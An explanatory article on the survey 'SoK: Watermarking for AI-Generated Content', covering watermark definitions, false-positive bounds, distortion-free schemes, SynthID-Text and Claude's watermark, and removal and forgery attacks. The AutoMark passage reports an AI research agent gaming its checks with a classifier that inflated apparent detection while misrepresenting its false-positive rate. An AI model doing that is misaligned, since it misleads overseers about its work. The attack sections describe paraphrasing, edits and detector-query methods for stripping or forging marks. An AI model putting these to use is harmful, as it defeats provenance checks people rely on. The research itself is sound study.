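# "SoK: Watermarking for AI-Generated Content": definitions, properties, attacks and policy uses

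## The paper and its definition of a watermark

A watermark for AI-generated content is a signal that a system hides in a text, image, recording or video while a model generates it, and that a matching detector can find later. People should not notice the signal. Google marks text from its Gemini chatbot this way, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that it would do the same for its future models.

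*SoK: Watermarking for AI-Generated Content* surveys research on watermarks for AI output. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security. Xuandong Zhao, Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and eleven co-authors posted the paper in November 2024, revised it in June 2025 and published it at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They reviewed more than 100 papers, along with laws and industry standards. Christ and Gunn devised one of the text schemes under review, and Gunn, Zhao and their co-author Dawn Song devised the image scheme that comes out best in the paper's comparison table.

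Earlier surveys mostly dealt with marks in ordinary digital media, or marks inside a neural network that help its owner prove theft. *SoK: Watermarking for AI-Generated Content* covers marks in what a model produces. It gives one set of definitions for text, images, audio and video, and focuses mostly on what a scheme can guarantee. *A Taxonomy of Watermarking Methods for AI-Generated Content* (Fernandez et al., 2025) instead classifies schemes by whether the mark is added after generation, during generation, or to the model's own parameters. The SoK paper is easy to confuse with another survey from the same month, by Ren, Yang and colleagues (2024), which also has "SoK" in its title and covers the role and future of such watermarks.

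### Why not keep logs, or look for AI style?

A company could save everything its model produces and search the archive whenever someone asks about a suspicious text, but this creates problems of privacy and scale. The archive would hold every user's output and grow with every answer, and each check would have to search all of it.

Detectors that look for traits of AI writing, such as unusually predictable wording, need no archive and no help from the model's maker. But they can mistake human writing for AI writing when the styles are similar, and Weixin Liang and colleagues showed in 2023 that they are biased against non-native English writers. The traits also fade as models get better at writing like people. OpenAI released such a detector in January 2023 and withdrew it within months because it was too inaccurate.

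"SoK: Watermarking for AI-Generated Content" favors watermarks over trait detectors and logs, since a watermark needs no record of what users generated and its error rate can be based on a calculation about a secret key. However, a trait detector can be used on any model's output, while a watermark detector finds only the marks it has the key for. Logs also have an advantage. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues found that searching an archive still catches text after a paraphrasing program has reworded it.

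### The four algorithms

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities, and the software uses them to draw the next token at random. Most text watermarks replace some of the randomness in that draw with choices that look random but are determined by a key. They can't mark text where one token is almost certain to come next, a condition the field calls low entropy.

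The SoK paper describes any scheme, for any kind of content, through up to four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Key | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | generation key | a prompt, and sometimes a message | a watermarked response |
| Detect | detection key | any content | true or false |
| Decode | decoding key | any content | the hidden message |
| Attribute | attribution key | any content | true or false, for an exact match with a watermarked response |

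A useful scheme has the first and at least one of the others. In many schemes, some or all of the keys are the same. Detect and Attribute have to be separate because detection should survive small edits and attribution should not.

A zero-bit watermark indicates only that it is present. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message of *k* bits, which could identify the model version or the user. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 versions. Images, audio and video have room for such messages, but practical text watermarks rarely carry more than a few bits.

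Under the paper's definition, if Detect returns true, the content "is not independent of" the detection key. This doesn't establish that a machine wrote the content, because a person may have quoted the model or asked it to tidy a draft. Anthropic similarly describes its mark as a way to determine the likelihood that Claude was involved in writing a text.

All of this also assumes that whoever runs the detector has the right key. Without the key, it is hard even to tell whether a model has a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran a published test that needs no key on a Claude model that Anthropic says is watermarked. The test did not detect the watermark in any of ten initial configurations, though it did detect one in a local model at comparable sample sizes.

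The authors compare schemes on six properties:

- quality: how far the watermark changes what the model produces, which ranges from small distortion to changes nobody can feasibly notice
- false positive rate: how often the detector flags content made independently of the key
- robustness: whether the mark survives editing, compression and the like
- unforgeability: whether an outsider can produce content that passes as the model's
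- messages: whether the mark can carry information
- efficiency: what generation and detection cost in computing

### Detection by counting green tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known text scheme, which the SoK paper calls the green-red watermark. Before generating each token, the software combines the previous token with the key and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest. The software adds a fixed bias δ to the logit of every green token, then samples the next token as usual.

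If two words are equally likely, one green and one red, and δ is 2, the green word's probability rises from 50% to about 88%. But if the model has just written "Barack" and gives "Obama" a probability of 99.9%, that probability stays above 99% even if "Obama" is red. The bias therefore mainly affects word choice where several words would do. An earlier, "hard" version of the scheme banned red tokens outright, which would sometimes have made "Obama" impossible.

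The detector doesn't need the model. It needs the text and the key, from which it rebuilds each split and counts the green tokens. In a text of T tokens written without the key, about γT should be green. The z-score measures how far the actual count lies above that, in standard deviations:

z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If γ = 0.5 and 140 of a text's 200 tokens are green, the expected count without a watermark is 100 and the standard deviation is √50, about 7.07, so z = 40 / 7.07 = 5.66. Under the normal approximation, about 1 in 130 million unwatermarked texts would score that high. A text with 35 green tokens out of 50 has the same 70% share, but its z-score is only 2.83, which about 1 in 430 unwatermarked texts would reach. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which corresponds to about 3 false flags per 100,000 unwatermarked texts. This threshold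 flags the longer text but not the shorter one. At a 70% green share, a text needs just over 100 tokens to be flagged.

In their own test, with γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and texts of about 200 tokens from a small open model, watermarked texts had an average of 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of these texts. The misses were mostly low-entropy texts, such as passages the model had memorised and reproduced nearly word for word. There were no false flags at this setting, but the test used only about 500 texts, too few to verify a false-flag rate of 3 in 100,000.

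Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, did a much bigger check. They ran detectors on 100,000 Wikipedia passages under ten keys each, and false flags were far more common than the z-score implied. One reason is that the bell curve fits short texts badly. An exact binomial calculation puts 35 green out of 50 at about 1 in 300, where the z-score gives 1 in 430. (For 140 out of 200 the two nearly agree.)

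Repetition causes larger errors. The z-score treats tokens as independent, but a repeated phrase gets the same colours every time. One unwatermarked passage with many repeated line breaks got a p-value of 10⁻²¹, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already recommended counting each combination of a token and its preceding context only once. With that correction and the exact test, the measured rates matched the theory, except for a small excess in schemes whose lists do not depend on context. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) also reports that skipping repeats brings the measured rate much closer to the stated one.

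### What the false positive rate promises

Definition 3.4 of the SoK paper says that a detector has a false positive rate of at most ε if, for any fixed content x,

Pr[Detect(x) = true] ≤ ε,

where the probability is over the random choice of the detection key. The order matters: the text comes first, and then someone draws the key without regard to it. If a dishonest owner could pick the key after seeing the text, the bound would mean nothing.

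Definition 3.4 bounds the false-positive rate for "any fixed content", a strong requirement that "SoK: Watermarking for AI-Generated Content" treats as essential. A rate measured on English news articles, for example, gives no assurance about Finnish poetry or a student's writing in a second language. If the bound held only for certain kinds of writing, the detector might flag other kinds disproportionately, which is the complaint against trait-based detectors. Because the bound covers any fixed content, the definition doesn't need to describe human writing. A detector without a key can't meet the bound, because if it flags a text once, it flags that text with probability 1.

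Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) show the difference in *AutoMark*, where they had AI research agents try to invent better text watermarks. Under an early version of the checks, one agent combined a real watermark test with a classifier it had trained to tell its own watermarked text from human text. The detector's false positive rate on human writing was supposedly 1%, but the classifier had learned to recognise AI prose in general, and it flagged 31% of chatbot replies that had no watermark. Because the classifier did not use the key, it would have flagged those replies under every key, so the scheme failed a requirement that is essentially Definition 3.4.

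Definition 3.4 is weaker than it looks for widely copied passages, such as a standard software licence, because a provider reuses one key, or a few, rather than drawing a new one for every check. Once the key is fixed, the usual detector gives the same answer for the same text every time. If that key wrongly flags the licence, everyone who submits it gets flagged. With ε at 1 in 1,000 and 10,000 such passages in circulation, a scheme that just meets the bound would permanently flag about ten of them, on average. The scheme would still satisfy the definition, because only 1 key in 1,000 wrongly flags any given passage.

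*Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in image watermarking, where a "false alarm" can be defined with a fixed key and a random image, or with a fixed image and a random key. The SoK paper uses the second definition, under which the probability is usually easier to calculate accurately because the designer knows exactly how keys are drawn. But the first definition applies to someone accused on the basis of a deployed detector's result, because the detector's key is already fixed.

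Gloaguen and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to show how much a false positive rate measured over random keys can differ from one measured over texts with a fixed key. Their detector uses the key to divide the vocabulary at random into a hundred classes, and flags a text if its last token is in the first class. Any given text has a 1 in 100 chance of being flagged under a random key. But if the key puts the full stop in the first class, the detector flags most human writing. Realistic schemes have a milder form of the problem. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) points out that texts share common word pairs, so a key that makes those pairs green raises the scores of many texts at once.

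Gloaguen and colleagues add a second requirement, "soundness given a key". For any distribution of unwatermarked texts and any threshold α, at most a share β of keys may have a false positive rate above α on those texts. They set β at 5%. A scheme that meets the first requirement will also meet the second if its p-values (the chance that an unwatermarked text would score at least as high) are multiplied by 1/β, here 20. After this correction, the average false positive rate over all keys is at most αβ, so no more than a share β of keys can exceed α. The correction also makes the detector miss more watermarks. Replacing it with a looser one, just strict enough to pass their empirical test, raised detection of paraphrased text by 13 to 15 percentage points for the best scheme from one agent. Without any correction, two established schemes failed the test in the configurations they tried. One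 was SynthID, the Google method that Claude's watermark is a version of. This result doesn't measure Google's or Anthropic's deployed detector, which may use other settings.

Even the stricter rule allows the licence to be falsely flagged. If the "distribution" is that one passage, its false positive rate under any key is either 0 or 1, and the rule allows a rate of 1 for up to 5% of keys. A smaller ε makes such keys rarer, but a detector using one would still flag the licence every time.

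Testing the actual key before using it does help. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, tried 50 candidate keys for each configuration on unwatermarked text, kept the one whose p-values were closest to what they should be, and then checked its false positive rate on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. Choosing among 50 keys raises the worst-case bound on the chance of a false positive for an untested passage from ε to 50ε, which seems acceptable if ε is tiny. A provider could also run well-known licences, prayers and song lyrics through the detector and reject any key that flags them, though this protects only the passages that someone thought to include.

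## Whether a watermark changes the output

False positives matter most to people who write their own text, while people who use the model are more likely to ask whether a watermark makes its answers worse. The SoK paper ranks the possible assurances that it doesn't from weakest to strongest, starting with experiments and ending with a cryptographic guarantee.

In the experiments, developers have people or another model rate watermarked answers, or measure how well the watermarked model does on standard tasks. These experiments can cover many answers, but only for the prompts tested. The other three assurances are mathematical and hold for every prompt.

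### Low distortion

Definition 3.1 measures distortion as the distance between two probability distributions, for the worst possible prompt and hidden message:

max ½ Σ | Pr[model writes x] − Pr[watermarked model writes x] |

The sum runs over all possible responses x, or over single tokens if the scheme works token by token. The second probability is an average over random keys. A value of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no outputs in common.

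Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the green-red scheme colours one green and the other red, with equal chance of either. With δ = 2, the more likely word's probability rises to 0.985 if it is green and falls to 0.549 if it is red. The average is about 0.77, so the distortion is 0.13, the drop from the original 0.9.

This effect is for one token, and it can build up over several. Over ten such choices in a row, each with a fresh split, the chance of getting the likelier word every time falls from 35% to 7%. Averaging over keys can also hide a bias. If two words are equally likely, each is green under half the keys, so the average distortion is zero even though every key strongly favours one of them.

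### Distortion-free: one perfect answer

In Definition 3.2, a program receives one response, may query the original model, and then guesses whether the response has a watermark. The scheme is computationally distortion-free if any efficient program is at most negligibly more likely to answer "watermarked" when there is a watermark than when there isn't. "Negligibly" means that the gap shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial as the security parameter, which governs key length, increases. If this also holds for programs with unlimited computing time, the scheme is statistically distortion-free.

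The computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised a scheme of this kind while on leave at OpenAI. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), he proposed replacing the random draw of each token with a keyed function whose results look random to anyone without the key. For each candidate token, the function uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a number r between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token.

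This rule preserves the probabilities exactly if the r values are uniformly random. In the earlier example, the words with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 get the numbers r₁ and r₂. The less likely word is chosen if r₂^10 > r₁^(1/0.9), or equivalently if r₁ < r₂^9. For a given r₂, this happens with probability r₂^9, which averages exactly 0.1 as r₂ ranges from 0 to 1.

To detect the watermark, the key holder recomputes r for each token and adds up −ln(1 − r), which Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* (2026) explains. Unwatermarked tokens contribute 1 on average. When two words are equally likely, the watermarked choice contributes 1.5 on average, because the scheme picks the word with the higher r. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* calls this the Gumbel Softmax Scheme and notes that it needs a nonzero "temperature", the setting that controls how much the model varies its choices.

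The scheme is distortion-free only if no short run of tokens repeats within the response. When one repeats, the scheme reuses the same r values, so its choices are no longer independent.

### Undetectable: any number of answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot with the Gumbel watermark to flip a coin. Half of all keys give heads, so a single answer looks as random as a fair coin flip. But the company uses one key, so the same prompt produces the same r values. If the user asks twenty times and the first answer is heads, the other nineteen are too. A fair coin would give twenty identical results in only about one of every 520,000 sets of twenty flips. Longer answers repeat in the same way.

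The scheme is therefore distortion-free but still easy to notice. A company could rotate among many keys, but the detector would have to try them all, which takes longer and raises the false positive rate.

Definition 3.3 rules out this problem. The guessing program can now send any number of prompts, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers, before it guesses whether the watermark is on. A scheme is undetectable if no efficient program can guess noticeably better than chance. (No scheme can achieve this against unlimited computing power.) An undetectable watermark can't noticeably lower any quality score that a computer can calculate efficiently, even one calculated over thousands of answers, because a drop in the score would reveal it. The definition doesn't require the watermark to survive editing.

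Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir built an undetectable text watermark by delaying when it starts. The software first samples tokens normally and adds up how surprising they were. A token with probability p adds log₂(1/p) bits, so a token with a 50% probability adds one bit and a certain one adds none. Once the total passes a threshold, the software feeds those opening tokens and the key into the keyed function and uses the result to choose the rest.

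With a 40-bit threshold, another answer to the same prompt would have at most about a one-in-a-trillion chance of starting with the same tokens, and so the random-looking numbers would almost never repeat. An answer that only gives the result of a coin flip has just one bit of entropy, so the software would never start marking it.

Changing a single token in the opening removes the watermark. A version that restarts in blocks survives cropping but not word substitutions.

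Christ and Gunn's later scheme uses a pseudorandom code to tolerate edits. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some symbols change, but the redundancy creates visible patterns. Under the definition in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026), the codewords of a pseudorandom code instead look like uniform random strings to anyone with limited computing power and no key.

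The software draws a fresh codeword for each response and biases the text towards it. Suppose a model writes only 0s and 1s, and would normally write 1 with probability 0.9. If the codeword has a 1 in that position, the software writes 1. If it has a 0, the software writes 1 with probability 0.8. The overall probability of a 1 is still 0.9, but the text now agrees with the codeword 60% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated text. The decoder has to tolerate many mismatches anyway, so it can also tolerate some edits.

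The guarantee depends on an unproved assumption. According to *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026), existing constructions assume that "learning parity with noise" is hard. This problem amounts to solving a large system of yes-or-no equations when some of the answers are wrong. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) aims for a watermark that survives a small number of edits, even when the person making them has the secret key.

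The SoK paper said in 2025 that nobody had yet used these codes in a practical language-model watermark. It isn't clear that this has changed, since these later papers are theoretical and the published accounts of Gemini's and Claude's watermarks describe a different method.

### Images, audio and video

Pseudorandom codes are more developed for images. A latent diffusion model starts with a latent, which is a block of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and turns it into a picture step by step. A detector can run the steps backwards to estimate the starting numbers, so a scheme can hide its mark in them.

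The Tree-Ring watermark sets concentric rings in the latent's frequency pattern to zero. This makes the latent visibly different from ordinary random noise, and the SoK paper reports that the images are lower in quality and less varied.

In Gaussian Shading, a subtler method, the key fixes which of the numbers are positive and which are negative but leaves their sizes random. Zijin Yang and colleagues, who devised it, proved that a single image has the right distribution and called the method's performance lossless. But every image made with the same key starts from the same pattern of signs, which reduces variety across images, as in the coin-flip problem.

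The PRC watermark, by three of the SoK paper's authors, uses a pseudorandom code to choose a fresh sign pattern for each image. If the code's assumption holds, the watermark is undetectable, so it shouldn't measurably reduce quality or variety, even over many images. Stable Signature retrains the part of the model that turns the latent into a picture, so that every image carries a fixed signature. It has no mathematical quality guarantee, and the SoK paper says it makes images worse.

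The SoK paper has only one paragraph on audio and video, and describes few schemes designed for generative AI in those media. Video methods mostly use traditional watermarks or mark each frame as a separate image. Audio methods often train a neural network to add a mark to synthetic speech. Google's SynthID family covers both media, and marks audio by altering spectrograms (pictures of sound frequencies over time). Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI both use SynthID for images.

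Text has less room for a watermark than images do because it has less entropy. Almost every generated image starts from a large block of random numbers, and small changes to them still give an acceptable image. A sentence offers only a few real word choices, and sometimes none. Better language models may make text harder to watermark, since larger models tend to be more certain of the next word, and training on human feedback can narrow the choices further.

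### How SynthID-Text chooses a word

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Gemini uses. SynthID-Text picks each token through a knockout tournament. It combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a seed, which determines a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary in each round. It then draws candidates from the model's usual probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. The candidate with the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. The paper's usual setting is 30 rounds.

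Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (2026) gives an example of a three-round tournament between eight candidates for the word after "the weather today is cold and". The model gives "gray" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30%, "gloomy" 15% and "cloudy" 5%. The key gives "gray" the scores 1, 0, 1 for the three rounds and "overcast" the scores 0, 1, 0. The two words meet in the final, and "gray" wins because its third-round score is higher.

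With two competitors per match, neither word has an advantage on average over all keys. In the 0.9 and 0.1 example, the two candidates are different words 18% of the time, and only then can the scores affect the result. If the likelier word has the higher score, it wins all of those matches and its chance rises to 0.99. If it has the lower score, its chance falls to 0.81. These cases are equally common, so they cancel out. With three competitors they don't:

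| Method | Chance of the 0.9 word under one key | Average over keys |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Green-red, δ = 2, one word of each colour | 0.985 or 0.549 | 0.767 |
| Gumbel | 1 or 0 | 0.90 |
| One tournament round, two competitors | 0.99, 0.90 or 0.81 | 0.90 |
| One tournament round, three competitors | 0.999, 0.90 or 0.729 | 0.882 |

Google offers the version with more competitors for cases where detection matters more than quality. Gemini uses two.

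The detector averages the scores of the tokens in a text. Unwatermarked text should average 0.5. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) restates the theory that a chosen token's average score in a round is (3 − C)/4, where C is the chance that two draws give the same word. In the first round, this average is 0.625 for two equally likely words, 0.545 for the pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5 for a word the model is certain of, the same as with no watermark.

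To keep a whole response distortion-free, the software skips the watermark whenever the same four tokens have already been context in that response. It could also store contexts from earlier responses, which would preserve variety across responses but weaken detection and require more computing. Gemini's version stores contexts only from the current response, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that it somewhat reduces the variety between responses.

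### Tests on Gemini users

Google tested the watermark on live Gemini traffic. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared user ratings over about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. These rates are shares of the ratings people chose to give, so they are based on fewer than 20 million ratings.

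In a smaller controlled test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers that Gemma 7B-IT, a small open Google model, gave to 3,000 questions. Their ratings showed no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

This is good evidence that individual answers don't get noticeably worse. But no one in either test was asked to compare several answers to the same prompt, which is where the theory predicts a loss.

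### Claude's watermark and its critics

Anthropic says that its version of SynthID-Text changes only the source of the randomness, so it won't make Claude pick an obscure word like "nubilous" where it would normally write "overcast" or "grey". The company reports that internal tests found no impact on content, creativity or readability, but its announcement gives no figures. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the watermark for models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. On six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or related sampling settings.

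Anthropic compares the watermark to a game of Monopoly in which players replace the dice with the digits of pi, beginning at a random point. This works well for one game, but Claude's starting point depends on the key and the preceding words, so two answers that contain the same few words in a row can get the same numbers for the next word.

In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, the technology writer John Gruber (2026) objects to the whole idea of watermarking text. He argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, and he wants a model to choose the most precise word every time. His objection is fair against the green-red scheme, which can make the model's preferred word less likely on average. It is weaker against a distortion-free scheme. A model that gives the better word a 90% chance already picks the other one 10% of the time without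 a watermark, and a distortion-free watermark keeps those odds the same when averaged over keys.

Anthropic's description suggests that Claude's version is distortion-free, but this is harder to check because, as Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) notes, the company has not published its exact production settings.

Keyvan's objection about repeated answers, in *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (2026), seems to me the better one. Google's own supplement says that watermarked responses to the same prompt resemble each other more than unwatermarked ones do, and that this could hurt a system that generates many responses and picks the best. Keyvan adds that this also affects someone who presses "retry" for a new ending to a sentence, or who asks a question several times to see whether the answers agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if the key has biased all the answers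 in the same direction.

Keyvan also cites a trial by the consultant Natzir Turrado, who ran SynthID-Text on an open model and asked the model five times to describe a trip to a coastal town. Four of the five answers opened almost identically. Five answers are too few to estimate the size of the effect, though the result fits what Google reported.

### Can an outsider tell that the watermark is on?

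Comparing answers to similar prompts can also reveal the watermark. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) ran SynthID-Text on their own copy of a model and sent it many similar prompts. A test they designed for green-red schemes consistently detected the watermark without the key, with a p-value close to zero. The test works because the watermark favours the same words whenever the same tokens come before. The tester has to estimate correctly how many preceding tokens the scheme uses, since an overestimate triggers the rule that switches the watermark off for repeated contexts.

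SynthID-Text in this default setting is therefore not undetectable under Definition 3.3. The researchers didn't test the Gemini app because it is unsuitable for thousands of similar prompts. They found no reliable evidence of a watermark in Gemini 1.5's developer interface, where Google had said there was none.

Anthropic calls Claude's pattern "undetectable to the reader", which is a much weaker claim than undetectability under Definition 3.3. A reader usually sees one answer and has no statistical test to run on it, while the definition allows an opponent to send as many prompts as time permits. Desyatirikov's failure to find Claude's watermark in ten initial configurations doesn't show that it meets the definition either, because an undetectable scheme has to defeat every efficient test, including untried ones.

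## Whether a watermark can be removed or forged

An imperceptible watermark may still be easy to remove. It may be damaged when a website compresses an image or a user shortens an essay, and some people will remove it on purpose. Others may want to add it to content that the model never produced. The SoK paper calls these two aims removal and forgery. It assumes that the attacker wants the content to stay useful, since anyone can remove a watermark by ruining the text.

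### Robustness depends on the channel

Definition 3.5 uses the word "channel" for whatever happens to content between generation and detection, from compression to deliberate editing. A detector is robust to a channel E with error ε if, for any prompt,

Pr[Detect(E(x)) = false and P(x) = true] ≤ ε,

where x is a watermarked response and the keys are random. P is a condition on the response, usually that it has enough entropy. If a user asks for the capital of France, the answer fails the condition, so a miss doesn't count against the scheme. A parallel version for Decode requires the hidden message to come out correctly.

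Calling a watermark "robust" without naming a channel therefore tells the reader very little. The mildest channel leaves the content unchanged, and robustness to it just means that the detector rarely misses unedited output. At the other extreme, a channel can ignore its input and always return, say, the first page of *Moby-Dick*. That page doesn't depend on the key, so by Definition 3.4 the detector flags it with a probability no higher than the false positive rate. No detector with a low false positive rate can therefore be robust to this channel. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, for example, the detector misses at least 99.9% of the time.

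Attackers need the text to remain useful, so real attacks fall between leaving it unchanged and replacing it entirely. The earlier text had 140 green tokens out of 200 and a z-score of 5.66. If someone without the key replaces half the tokens, about 70 of the 100 remaining tokens and 50 of the 100 new ones will be green. That total of 120 is 20 more than expected by chance, so the expected z-score falls to 20 / 7.07 = 2.83, well below the suggested threshold of 4.

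The damage is usually worse, because a token's colour also depends on the token before it. If half the tokens are replaced at random, only a quarter of the positions keep both their original token and the original token before it. The expected green count drops to 110 and the z-score to 1.41. On the same assumptions, replacing one token in six is enough to lower the expected z-score to just under 4. Longer texts can be edited more heavily and still be detected, but with half its tokens replaced at random, a text would need about 1,600 tokens to reach an expected score of 4.

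Editing weakens a watermark faster when the signal at each position depends on more of the preceding tokens. If someone changes 10% of the tokens at random, 81% of positions keep their signal when the scheme uses one preceding token, but only 59% do when it uses four, as SynthID-Text does.

### How often removal works

"SoK: Watermarking for AI-Generated Content" sorts removal attacks into three classes. Edits make small local changes, such as synonyms in a text or noise in an image. Regeneration passes the content through another, unwatermarked model, which paraphrases the text or redraws the image. In "downsampling", the user asks for more content than they want and keeps only part of it, which can disrupt text schemes that depend on the preceding tokens. The paper reports no known test of the equivalent attack on images.

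The attacker's access matters as much as the method. An attack is easier with a large sample of watermarked output or unlimited queries to the watermarked model. Having the model's internals, an unwatermarked copy of it, or another model that can paraphrase also helps. So does access to the detector, especially if it returns a score rather than just yes or no.

Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much the detector helps. They watermarked answers of about 360 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter open model, and attacked them with a 3-billion-parameter paraphraser or by changing up to 10% of the words. For forgery, they started from human answers. The detector's false positive rate was 1 in 1,000. These are the success rates for the single-key schemes:

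| Attack | Scheme | No detector access | Yes-or-no answers | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | Gumbel | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by rephrasing | Green-red | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100% |
| Removal by word edits | Gumbel | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Removal by word edits | Green-red | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | Gumbel | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
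| Forgery by rephrasing | Green-red | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Forgery by word edits | Gumbel | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Forgery by word edits | Green-red | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Keeping the detector secret does little to stop removal, because a small paraphrasing model can remove most watermarks without access to it. Access to a yes-or-no detector mainly lets an attacker stop editing once the watermark is no longer detected, so the text changes a little less. A detector that returns detailed scores is much more dangerous, particularly for forgery. Returning an overall p-value is nearly as risky as returning token scores, because an attacker can change one token and see how the p-value changes.

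In a separate test by Jovanović and colleagues, an off-the-shelf paraphraser removed SynthID-Text's watermark from more than 90% of texts that were originally about 1,000 tokens long, while keeping the meaning. The same paraphraser succeeded on only 2% and 26% of texts from two green-red schemes. Milis and colleagues' removal rate for green-red was much higher, at 90%, but their texts were about a third as long, and they used a different paraphraser and different watermark settings. Removal rates depend on the whole test set-up, so it can be misleading to quote one as a property of the scheme.

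In Google's own evaluation, cited by Jovanović and colleagues, paraphrasing also greatly reduced the detector's AUC, to 0.7 for 1,000-token texts. AUC is the chance that a random watermarked text scores higher than a random unwatermarked one, so guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

Anthropic gives no robustness figures for Claude. It says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely and that replacing every word will, though it questions whether the result still counts as AI-generated. That is a fair point if a person rewrote the text, but a much weaker one if another model did.

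### The impossibility theorem

Could a better scheme stop all this? Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that under certain assumptions it couldn't. They call a watermark "strong" if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the content significantly worse. A "weak" watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes. Their theorem says that strong watermarking is impossible if four premises hold:

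- The detector has a low false positive rate over random keys.
- The attacker can judge quality, meaning they can tell whether a changed response answers the prompt at least as well as the original.
- The attacker can make small random changes, each of which has some minimum chance of not lowering the quality.
- Small changes connect the good responses, so that a long series of them can lead from any good response to any other, and the series doesn't fall into a fixed cycle.

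The attacker starts with the watermarked response and repeatedly makes small changes, rejecting any that lower the quality below its starting level. After enough steps, the result is close to a random draw from all responses of at least that quality, so it still answers the prompt but depends very little on the original response. The probability of drawing each response depends on the prompt and on how the attacker makes changes, but not on the watermark key. The detector therefore flags the result about as rarely as it flags unwatermarked text.

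The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even which scheme the model uses. The number of attempted changes is at most proportional to the "mixing time" (the number of steps until the result no longer depends on the starting point) divided by the minimum chance that a change is harmless.

The basic theorem gives a success rate of about (1 − false positive rate)/2, or 45% if the false positive rate is 10%. The factor of one half appears because the theorem only assumes that good responses are connected at or above a median quality level. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) restates a fuller version that replaces the median with an adjustable percentile. If the assumption also holds for lower-quality responses, the success rate can approach the maximum of 1 − false positive rate.

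The assumption that an attacker can judge the quality of an output is fairly safe, and it becomes safer as models improve. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) point out in *Watermarking in the Sand* that the attacker can even ask the watermarked model itself to judge quality, because a yes-or-no answer has too little entropy to carry a watermark.

The premise about connected responses is easier to doubt. Zhang and colleagues argue that watermarking itself needs a large set of good responses, so a prompt with too few for the attack also has too few for a watermark. But a large set isn't necessarily connected. An essay for a policy and an essay against it can both be excellent, while most half-changed mixtures of the two are incoherent. The attacker may not have to get from one to the other, only far enough from the original to lose the watermark, but the theorem doesn't say how long that takes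 for a real essay. If the mixing time is enormous, the attack is impractical even though the theorem is true.

Their experiments suggest that removing a watermark is often practical. They used smaller models to propose and judge changes to 200-token news texts from Llama 2 7B. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-red scheme, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant with fixed lists, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a distortion-free scheme. GPT-4 then compared the texts before and after the attack, on a scale where −1 means it always strongly preferred the original. The averages were between −0.07 and −0.09. They probably understate the loss of quality, because the scale ignored slight preferences and the averages covered only successful attacks. Still, when the small model wrote 40 texts by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked version every time, so the attack wasn't just replacing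 good writing with the small model's.

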